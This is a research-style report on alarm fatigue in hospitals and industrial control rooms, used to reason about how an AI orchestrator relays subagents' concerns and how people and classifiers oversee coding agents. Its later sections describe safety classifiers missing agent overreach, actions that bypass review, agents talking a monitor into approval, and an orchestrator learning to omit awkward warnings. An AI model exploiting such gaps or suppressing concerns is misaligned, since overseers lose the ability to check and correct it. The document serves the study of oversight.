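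In six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides of drug alerts and judged 81.6% appropriate. Possible or definite harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Most of these harms could have had another cause, such as the illness itself. The sixfold difference still suggests that the reviewers' criteria distinguished riskier overrides from safer ones, and that doctors can be right to dismiss most of the alerts they override and still endanger patients by dismissing the others.

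An orchestrator should not adopt a fixed rule of dropping duplicates and always forwarding the equivalent of a kidney warning, because a category that deserves attention in one system can be nearly worthless in another. In one year, clinicians overrode all 37,100 kidney alerts of another kind, which recommended a change of dose. Reviewers judged 90.5% of a sample of those overrides appropriate, and only 12.5% of the sampled alerts had fired for a good reason. Somebody therefore has to check the record of the particular source, which can change suddenly. When the Boston hospital replaced its own carefully tuned software with a commercial product, the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

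Complaints are a poor substitute for such checks. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff felt no fatigue from the alerts in their records system, because the alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them.

### Counting the deaths

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made the best-known attempt to count the harm in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died and 13 suffered permanent loss of function.

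The Commission names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but doesn't say how many of the 80 deaths involved it. It does count events in which staff had wrongly switched alarms off (36), alarm systems were absent or inadequate (30), staff could not hear alarms everywhere (25) and settings were improper (21), with some events having several causes. Absent alarms cannot have caused fatigue, but switched-off alarms are harder to classify, because people switch alarms off when they can no longer stand them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of wearable monitors, describes hospitals that deliberately disabled alarms after earlier experience had exhausted the nurses.

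The true total may be much higher. Reporting is mostly voluntary, and the Commission warns that its reports cover only a small proportion of events and can't be used to estimate how common they are. A separate US Food and Drug Administration database contains reports of 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010, which industry experts also consider an undercount. Neither source counts the patients whom an alarm saved, so a hospital can't use them to work out how many alarms to remove.

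### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Hospitals can reduce alarms without much difficulty. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of nine studies, includes an American project that adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Nonactionable alarms fell by 43%, reportedly without compromising safety. Most of the studies are local improvement projects or comparisons without random assignment.

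The reduction in noise is obvious within days, but safety is much harder to establish because real emergencies are rare. If a unit has ten emergencies during a trial and the new settings silence one in ten on average, the trial still has a 35% chance of missing none, and the hospital would then report that nothing went wrong. A company that tests an orchestrator's filter on a few dozen jobs can likewise see the reduction in noise quickly, but may not find out whether the filter suppresses serious concerns.

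*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* has a stronger design. It is a randomised trial of alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up, and it counted falls, the outcome the alarms are meant to prevent. On wards that used the alarms heavily, cutting back was "non-inferior" to usual care, meaning that any increase in falls was within a margin the researchers considered acceptable. The result for removing the alarms entirely was uncertain. The trial also left it unclear whether these alarms prevent falls at all, so its finding about cutting back may not apply to alarms that do work.

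Some hospitals have a person screen alarms before they reach the nurse, the arrangement most like an orchestrator. *Telemetry monitor watchers reduce bedside nurses' exposure to alarms* (2017) describes a 545-bed hospital where two trained assistants watched the heart monitors of up to 96 patients. Over two months the system generated 20,775 alerts, and the watchers stopped 87% of them. Nobody needed to call the emergency team for any of the alerts that indicated a lethal rhythm. That is good evidence that most alerts were useless, but it would not reveal whether a watcher had wrongly stopped a less dramatic warning.

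The watchers had 15 seconds to stop an alert about a suspected lethal rhythm, 30 for an extremely fast or slow heartbeat, and 60 for a loose electrode or a low battery. If they did nothing, the system sent the alert to the nurse's phone, and then to the nurse in charge if the first nurse did not acknowledge it. An alert that the watchers overlooked therefore went through, whereas in the Claude Code sample script that deletes empty results, an oversight keeps information from getting through.

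Software can also help while leaving the decision to the nurse. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes an "alarm advisor" that displays a notice when a nurse keeps silencing the same alarm for the same patient. The nurse then decides whether to change the alarm's limit. Such a tool would have suited the San Francisco patient with more than 30,000 alarms.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that a commercial machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced almost 100 times fewer drug alerts than the hospital's older software. The alerts were five times more relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes of prescription. If the last figure is a rate per alert, as seems likely, the total number of changes fell to roughly a twelfth. Many of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but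 some may have been worth making, and the hospital can't work out how many from the rate per alert.

### From alarms to written concerns

A subagent's concern includes reasons, which is its biggest difference from an alarm. The nurse's phone showed only a room number and the word "monitor". The engineer's phone could show the whole warning about the untested backup, so she could judge it by its content even if the previous twenty messages were worthless. If she knows the system and can check the claim, she is in that respect more like the controller at the radar screen than the nurse in the corridor.

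Ancker and colleagues conclude that people respond to written alerts much as they do to sounds and lights, which is a reason not to expect too much from putting a concern into words. But the alerts in their study were standard texts triggered by a diagnosis or a prescription. People may pay more attention to a subagent's concern about one particular backup, though none of these studies tested that.

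A nurse can recognise a beep in a second, but a subagent's paragraph of reasons takes perhaps half a minute to read and longer to check. At half a minute each, 200 concerns would take the engineer an hour and forty minutes to read. It should therefore take far fewer concerns than alarms to overload someone. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which each additional message per week cut recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%.

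Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so a subagent's false alarm may read as well as a real one. If the engineer checks several persuasive warnings and finds nothing, she may start to distrust persuasive warnings. She needs details she can verify quickly, such as the name of the backup file and where the subagent looked for a test record.

The problem of repeated alarms probably carries over from hospitals to subagents with little change. Twenty copies of one model will tend to phrase their warnings alike, and a reader who has skimmed nineteen similar messages is likely to skim the twentieth. Repeated warnings often have a single source, as in San Francisco, where one patient produced 45% of the alarms checked. If one ambiguous instruction accounts for half of the 200 concerns, the orchestrator should correct the instruction and send the engineer at most one message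 about it.

Judging by the Swedish emergency departments, severity labels are also worth adopting, but only if they stay accurate. A monitor assigns severity by fixed rules, whereas a subagent can call anything critical. The orchestrator would therefore have to assign the labels itself and compare them with what later turned out to be true.

The hospital studies have little bearing on how the orchestrator responds to 200 warnings, because it doesn't get tired and can read all of them. Only studies of language models can show whether a run of false alarms makes it discount the next warning.

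## Alarm floods in industrial control rooms and the rules for silencing alarms

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have the same trouble with alarms as hospitals, but their situation is closer to the engineer's night. One or two operators supervise a whole plant through screens, and when something breaks, the alarms arrive within minutes of each other. These industries also have written rules for who may silence an alarm, for how long and with what record, which bear directly on what an orchestrator may hold back.

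### Eleven minutes at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire. The staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. In one of its columns an outlet valve had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, and the only way out was through relief valves to the flare, where a refinery burns off gas it can't use. A drum on the way to the flare, meant to catch stray liquid, overfilled. Liquid then entered a pipe built for gas, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded some five hours after the storm, injuring 26 people.

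Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated and counted 275 alarms for two operators in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The operators missed the most important alarm, which warned of a high level in the flare drum. The control system gave 87% of its alarms high priority, so the priority label didn't help them find it.

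The screens also gave no proper overview of the process, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the case. A display that compared the liquid entering the column with the liquid leaving it would have revealed the closed valve, whatever the control system indicated. The summary also lists poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had assessed for danger, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down as causes. Fewer alarms might therefore not have prevented the explosion.

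The alarms in a flood like this can all be true. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2019) points out that one event in a plant can set off many alarms at roughly the same time. When a valve closes, the pressure rises on one side of it, the flow drops on the other, and a level climbs somewhere else, so each alarm reports a real change. Hospitals can make alarms more trustworthy by removing false ones, but that would do little against a flood of true ones. The flood also comes when operators have the least time to read it.

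A remedy that groups alarms by cause and shows operators only the cause can hide consequences that need their own response. The flare drum alarm was a consequence of the closed valve, but a system that reported every consequence only as "outlet valve closed" would have hidden the most serious danger in the plant. The drum needed action, such as cutting the feed or pumping the liquid out, whether or not anybody had found the valve. An orchestrator that groups repeated concerns by cause should likewise keep separate any consequence that calls for a different action from its cause.

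### An alarm must ask for something

HSE published its full report on Milford Haven in 1997, and research it had commissioned on alarm systems followed in 1998. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition (2024), which it describes as the leading guide to good practice for alarm systems. ISA issued a formal standard for the process industries, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and updated it in 2016, according to ISA (2024). The international counterpart is IEC 62682, whose second edition dates from 2022.

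ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response. Under this definition, a signal that requires no response isn't an alarm, even if it is accurate, and belongs in a log. An alarm that comes too late for the operator to respond is badly designed. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* also says operators should have time to carry out a defined response before the condition gets worse.

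Since each alarm asks for work, the number of alarms has to fit the amount of work a person can do. ABB, a maker of control systems, gives EEMUA 191's target as fewer than one alarm in ten minutes during steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of a major upset. Emerson, another maker, publishes a somewhat looser set of typical targets, each with a limit beyond which the plant should act:

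| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | 1–2 | more than 3 |
| Average alarms per operator in an hour | fewer than 12 | more than 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
| Alarms with high priority | about 5% | over 15% |
| Alarms with medium priority | about 15% | over 25% |
| Alarms with low priority | about 80% | under 50% |

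The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, the rate was about 250 in ten minutes.

If the migration takes eight hours, its 200 concerns arrive at 25 an hour, which is above Emerson's action limit but well below a flood. But these limits are for an operator who is awake, at the controls and trained in the response to each alarm. The engineer's limit must be far lower, because she is in bed and each concern is a paragraph she has never seen before.

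The priority shares are a check on inflated priorities. Whoever configures an alarm has reason to call it high priority, because nobody gets blamed for giving an alarm too high a priority. In an engineering dissertation, Hills found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the share the standard allows. An orchestrator that labels its subagents' concerns could use the same check, and would have to justify calling 60 of the 200 urgent. But it shouldn't treat the shares as a quota. If 10% of the concerns really are urgent, downgrading half of them to reach 5% would hide real problems.

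According to ABB, under EEMUA 191 a plant's management cannot hold an operator accountable for overlooking an important alarm if it has failed to bring alarm rates down to a reasonable level. By the same reasoning, the orchestrator in the migration doesn't fulfill its duty by sending the engineer all 200 concerns, and neither do the people who set it up to do so.

### Making each alarm justify itself

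Plants meet these targets mainly through rationalisation, a review in which a group must justify every alarm. The review starts from the plant's alarm philosophy, a document that sets out its principles for alarms. The group then goes through the alarms one at a time. For each, according to the consultancy exida, it records the cause, the consequence, the corrective action, the time available to respond, the priority and the reading at which the alarm sounds. If the group can't name an action for the operator to take, it removes the alarm. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* advises the group to consider the consequences of missing an alarm before setting its priority.

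Suppose a storage tank has three alarms, at 80%, 90% and 95% full. The operator doesn't need to do anything at 80%, so the group deletes that alarm and leaves the reading on the screen. At 90% he should close the inlet, and he has twelve minutes before the tank overflows. At 95% he should stop the pump, with six minutes left. The two remaining alarms have different actions and deadlines, which the operator can look up while the alarm is sounding.

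The backup warning from the migration passes this review easily. The cause is that nobody has a record of testing the backup, and the consequence is the possible loss of the customer records. The engineer has until five in the morning to respond, either by postponing the deletion or by ordering a trial restore. Subagents should report all their concerns in this form, especially the deadline, so that the orchestrator knows how long it can investigate.

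However, a plant's engineers have known the plant for years and have time to argue about whether to delete an alarm that has no response. A subagent's concern is usually new. If the orchestrator can't think of a response, there may be nothing to do, or the engineer may know of something the orchestrator doesn't. "No response available" is therefore a much weaker reason for an orchestrator to discard a concern than for a plant's engineers to delete an alarm.

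Operators with fewer alarms may still not understand what their plant is doing. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* warns that companies struggle to cut alarms while preserving operators' awareness of the plant. At Milford Haven, an operator with ten alarms and no overview of the process might still have believed that the valve was open.

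### Three authorised ways to silence an alarm

Even a well-chosen alarm can sound when it shouldn't, for example because a sensor has worn out or a unit is starting up and passing through conditions that would be abnormal at other times. ISA-18.2 allows three ways of silencing an alarm in such cases and calls all of them "suppression". Control engineers thus use the word for an authorised act, whereas an orchestrator suppresses a concern when it sets the concern aside without an answer to it or the authority to settle it.

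Shelving lets an operator silence an alarm temporarily. For example, if a worn level sensor's reading hovers around the alarm limit and sets off the alarm every thirty seconds, the operator can shelve the alarm while a technician cleans the sensor. The system sets a time limit, often no longer than a shift, and brings the alarm back when the time runs out, even if everyone has forgotten about it. It also records each shelving and keeps a visible list of shelved alarms, which the next shift can check. The plant can bar operators from shelving its most important alarms, or require a supervisor's approval.

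Operators are allowed to shelve an alarm because they are the people it is meant to warn, and they have already heard it when they decide to do without the reminder for a while. An orchestrator can copy the timer and the list used for shelving, but that reason doesn't apply when it withholds a concern, because it is deciding for an engineer who hasn't heard the concern.

Suppression by design comes closer to what an orchestrator does, because it can stop an alarm before the operator ever hears it. Engineers program the system to silence an alarm under stated conditions that make it meaningless. For example, a low-flow alarm on a pump means nothing while the operators have deliberately switched the pump off. Another common rule, according to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, silences the "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same reading has sounded. The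 suppression ends automatically when the condition does. Because no operator makes the decision at the time, the engineers have to justify, document and test the rule beforehand, under the same procedure as any other change to the plant. The operators can still call up a list of suppressed alarms.

Hills estimated that such targeted suppression, together with work on certain alarms, could cut alarm rates by 30%. An orchestrator could use a similar rule to hold back warnings about differences in the count, like the one about 4,000 missing orders, until the copying finishes.

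Rules that silence alarms based on the plant's state can fail when the system has that state wrong. At Milford Haven, the system showed a crucial valve as open when it was shut, so a rule that silenced alarms whenever the valve was open would have silenced them wrongly. An orchestrator with an outdated plan can make the same mistake, for example by treating a table that holds 12,000 invoices as empty. Before such a rule discards a concern, the orchestrator should confirm the rule's condition from a source other than its plan.

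Removal from service is for maintenance. When technicians take a gas detector away to recalibrate it, its alarm has to stay off until they finish. Nobody can predict exactly how long that will take, so plants use a written record instead of a timer. Somebody with authority over the area approves the removal, and the record gives the reason, the approval, any test the alarm must pass before it returns to service, and what will replace it in the meantime, such as a portable detector or a person who checks the area every half hour.

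An orchestrator that ignores a faulty subagent can easily forget to replace the check that subagent was doing. Suppose the subagent that compares old records with new ones loses access to the old database and reports every record as missing. The orchestrator is right to ignore these reports, but no subagent is comparing the records now, so it has to give the job to another subagent or tell the engineer that the check has stopped.

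All three methods leave a trace. Norwegian design principles published by the research institute SINTEF distinguish hiding an alarm from removing it, though their terms can confuse a newcomer. "Suppression" takes an alarm off the main displays but leaves it available at a more detailed level, while "filtering" makes it unavailable everywhere. An orchestrator that leaves a discarded concern out of its summary but keeps it in a list the engineer can open has only suppressed it in this sense. If it also deletes the entry, it has filtered the concern, and the engineer can never find out that discarding it was a mistake.

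Operators also silence alarms informally. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) describes plants where alarm settings change from one operator to the next, and attributes this to the lack of a procedure for managing changes. An operator who raises a limit from 90% to 99% has silenced the alarm for most purposes, but the alarm won't appear on any list of silenced alarms.

### The gas detectors on the Deepwater Horizon

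The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm had been "inhibited", according to Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010). He said the managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. He had discovered the setting about a year before the explosion. In Truthdig's *Alarms Were Disabled on Doomed Oil Rig*, he attributes the decision to everyone from the offshore installation manager down and says the captain agreed. In a press extract from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he says he reported the matter to his supervisors,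 who told him the orders were to leave it as it was.

Transocean denied that this was an oversight or a matter of convenience. According to NBC News' *Worker*, the company said the crew could change the settings so that the general alarm wouldn't sound every time something minor set off one of hundreds of local alarms. It also cited an inspection in the first half of April that had found "no detectors inhibited", and released statements from crew members who had heard alarms.

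The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) gives a more precise account. Somebody in one of three control locations had to set off the general alarm manually. The crew's standard practice was to inhibit a number of individual detectors, which still reported gas to the control panel but sounded no alarm. The inspection that Transocean cited ended six days before the explosion, so it is evidence against a year of unbroken inhibition but doesn't establish the settings that night. The crew's statements don't establish much either, because the general alarm did sound once the explosions began.

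gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from a maritime news site, defends the practice. An inhibited detector works as designed and the bridge still sees its signal, and there's no reason to wake the whole crew because somebody is welding or has left a shower running. This is a sensible arrangement in principle, and it is also an orchestrator's: every signal reaches the bridge, which decides whether the sleeping crew will hear of it.

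The arrangement depends on the bridge crew acting when they should. The rig's rules required the officer on watch to sound the general alarm once two gas detectors had gone off. That night several went off and she acknowledged them, but the general alarm did not sound until the explosions. "It was a lot to take in," she testified. The Coast Guard concluded that the many alarms had probably overwhelmed the bridge crew. Nobody had trained her to shut down the engines when gas appeared, and the detectors in the engines' air intakes were not set to do it automatically. Shutting them down might have prevented or delayed the explosion near the engine rooms.

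It is unclear how much an earlier alarm would have helped. Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion, according to WBUR's *Worker* (2010). But the Coast Guard puts the first gas alarms, a call from the drill floor and the first explosion all at about 9:50 p.m., so the crew would have gained very little time.

The rig's managers had the same reasonable motive as an operator who shelves a chattering alarm, since people who are woken for nothing night after night stop getting up. If Williams is right about who gave the order, it isn't obvious that they lacked the authority either. But they used it to silence an alarm that still mattered. A low-flow alarm means nothing while the pump is off, whereas gas is just as explosive at night, when people who are asleep depend on the alarm more than people who are awake. They could have shelved the welding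 shop's detector while the welder was working and restored it when he finished. A detector set off by steam needed to be replaced or moved, and silencing it for good removed any pressure to do that.

The silencing also had no end date, and a bypassed safety system on the same rig shows how long such a decision can last. The system used pressurized clean air to keep gas out of a control panel on the drill floor, and it cut the power if the pressure dropped. Opening the panel's doors was enough to trigger the cut-out, so the crew bypassed it. A colleague told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the entire fleet did the same. Under a rule like the one for shelving, keeping the bypass that long would have meant renewing it every shift, more than 3,000 times, and someone would probably have fixed the doors instead.

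There was apparently no reliable register of inhibited detectors. Transocean's inspectors found none inhibited, but its technician testified that inhibiting them was standard practice. A record of who inhibited each detector, when and why would have quickly resolved the contradiction.

The engineer in the migration is also asleep. An orchestrator that holds the backup warning until breakfast to avoid waking her would be reasoning as the rig's managers did. If it wants to let her sleep while it looks for a record of a backup test, it can set a timer to send her the warning at four o'clock unless it finds the record first. She would still have an hour to stop the deletion.

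## Approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents

The earlier studies covered nurses and plant operators, whereas people who use AI agents face a stream of permission prompts. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving these prompts without reading them. A prompt contains no objection, unlike a subagent's concern, but the same person has to answer both. There is now a good deal of evidence on how people answer prompts.

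### One dangerous command per tester

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

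Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic compared them with the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed, so adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands blocked by about 0.6 percentage points. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

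Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Overload probably doesn't explain the decline, because each prompt stays open until the tester answers it, unlike the alarms at Milford Haven. Habituation fits better, as does a learned expectation that the next prompt will be harmless like the rest. But fatigue within the session can't explain why five in six testers approved the command even near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or failed to recognise the danger.

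They may also not have cared, since they were paid to complete an exercise in a throwaway environment and had little reason to refuse anything to protect code that wasn't theirs. The 13.6% therefore probably understates how often developers would block such a command on their own systems. Low stakes explain the decline less well, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning. A more serious doubt about the decline is that the testers who click fastest may also be the ones who get through 50 prompts, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

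Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the result supported a decision it announced in the same article, to start new sessions on most plans in auto mode. Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, accepts that people click through prompts but points out that the classifier still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

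Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence avoids the problem of an artificial environment, but the users had chosen their own mode, and somebody working on a production database may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous.

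### Which questions people still read

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user might approve just as many. Similarly, doctors are often right to override an alert. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known.

However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that people who approve nearly every command still read some of what the agent shows them. They don't necessarily read plans thirteen times as carefully, since a plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only be a way of asking for a better one.

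The two questions differ in ways that probably matter. Plans come up for approval rarely, before the agent has done the work, and users can judge them by what they want, which they know best. With permission prompts, which appear dozens of times a day, users must judge whether a technical command is safe, and they may have to work that out while the agent waits.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and its results fit this explanation. Developers seem to step in mostly when an agent departs from what they intended. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

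An orchestrator can use this when it words a concern. "Allow deletion of the old customer database?" is a permission prompt, and the engineer would probably approve it, since she ordered the deletion herself. "I can find no record that anyone has tested the backup. Should I postpone the deletion until a trial restore succeeds?" is closer to a plan. From it, she learns what has changed since she gave the order, and she gets a choice that only she can make. Nobody has tested whether people answer subagents' concerns better in this form, but it would be easy to try.

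People also turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Like the inhibition of gas detectors on the Deepwater Horizon, these settings can remain in effect after the reason for them has passed.

### Evidence from outside the company

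*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through an invented day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and 11 were needed for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

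Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven oversteps. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions in advance, leaving ten prompts that included all seven oversteps. This raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, but the group blocked only 53.9% of the oversteps. The result suggests that fewer and better prompts are not enough to restore people's attention.

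Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so people may not have lost any attention that needed restoring. Some of the oversteps were also mild. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have welcomed the call. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will judge well once a filter has removed the noise.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an overstep, they approved it two-thirds of the time. This group's rate of blocking oversteps was an estimated 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action, yet people in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. An engineer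 who tells her orchestrator to "ask me about anything serious" may feel similarly protected.

The participants in this experiment blocked actions far more often than Anthropic's testers did. One possible reason is that the prompts described each action's consequence in plain language, such as "permanently delete an old work timesheet". But the people, tasks and session lengths also differed.

Surveys of professionals confirm that approving without reading is common. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The share was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and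 this difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much and how long each developer had used agents.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About 48% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they check a request more closely if it would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges. This depends on noticing such requests, which people don't always do. One interviewee said that users of a tool that runs several agents at once can't really perceive what the subagents are doing.

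Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. This matters for any orchestrator that learns from its user. For example, an engineer who ignores five warnings about backups at the end of a long shift hasn't told the orchestrator to stop sending them.

None of these studies measured how attention changes over a long session. Wu and colleagues leave that as a hypothesis for others to test. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that one reviewer can't be the judge for many agents, but it only simulates a tiring reviewer. The independent work supports the claim that people approve agents' actions without reading them, but the evidence for the fall from 17% to 5% comes only from Anthropic's experiment.

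### A classifier that filters in two stages

Auto mode's classifier screens actions roughly as an orchestrator has to screen concerns, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives its error rates at each step. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check. Shell commands, requests to websites and most other actions that could do real harm go to the classifier. Its first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons at length before deciding. In effect, the first stage raises a concern and the second upholds or discards it.

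| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overstepping actions missed (52 tested) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in a thousand oversteps, the first stage alone would flag about nine of the ten real oversteps in 10,000 actions, along with about 850 harmless actions. About 1% of its flags would be correct, a rate similar to that of the alarms on the children's ward. With both stages, the classifier would flag about eight real oversteps and 40 harmless actions, so roughly one block in six would be justified, but it would miss about one more real overstep than the first stage alone.

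In most of the second-stage misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic reports that it has found no change to the instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

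An orchestrator would make the same error if it treated the engineer's order to delete the old database as an answer to the backup warning.

The 17% is also uncertain because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes oversteps that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

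A filter can do much worse on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was deliberately vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 37% of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 32% of the rest. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so the figures may be out of date. The tasks also differ from everyday use, but they are relevant here because vague instructions are what make a careful subagent raise a concern.

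Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds the agent's explanations because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the step. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching oversteps when it also saw the agent's text and tool results. An orchestrator can't easily judge a subagent's objection this way, because its own arguments for the plan are already in its context. A separate model could judge the objection without seeing those arguments. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex also uses a separate agent to approve or deny actions, but only those that cross the boundary of the agent's protected workspace.

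Auto mode uses a classifier to check a subagent's work both when the orchestrator assigns it and when the subagent finishes. The first check is needed because whatever an orchestrator asks for looks authorised to the subagent. The second check reviews everything the subagent did, in case a planted instruction took control of it. If something looks suspicious, the classifier delivers the subagent's report with a security warning attached.

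Adding a warning to a suspect report is better than discarding the report, which would also lose any good work or valid concern in it. But the warning goes to the orchestrator, which may leave it out of its summary.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed without interrupting anyone. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it has no way to ask. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks, so the limit should rarely interrupt people unnecessarily. However, the limits count all blocks equally, regardless of severity. A single blocked attempt to wipe a production database wouldn't trigger them, although the agent may still decide to consult the user.

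Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the deletion at five in the morning is such a change. Anthropic's experiment is not a reason to avoid waking the engineer for that one decision, because the testers saw the dangerous command in a series of routine ones.

### Agents that wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents makes people worse at overseeing them, and they blame the design of the agents more than the people. If they are right, better filtering may not be enough.

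The argument is that users have two jobs, getting the task done and supervising the agent that does it. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation they need to catch a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system becomes more capable.

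Developers may train agents on user approval, treating it as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write that way, and users will scrutinise them even less. An orchestrator trained this way could learn to leave awkward concerns out of its summaries without anyone intending it.

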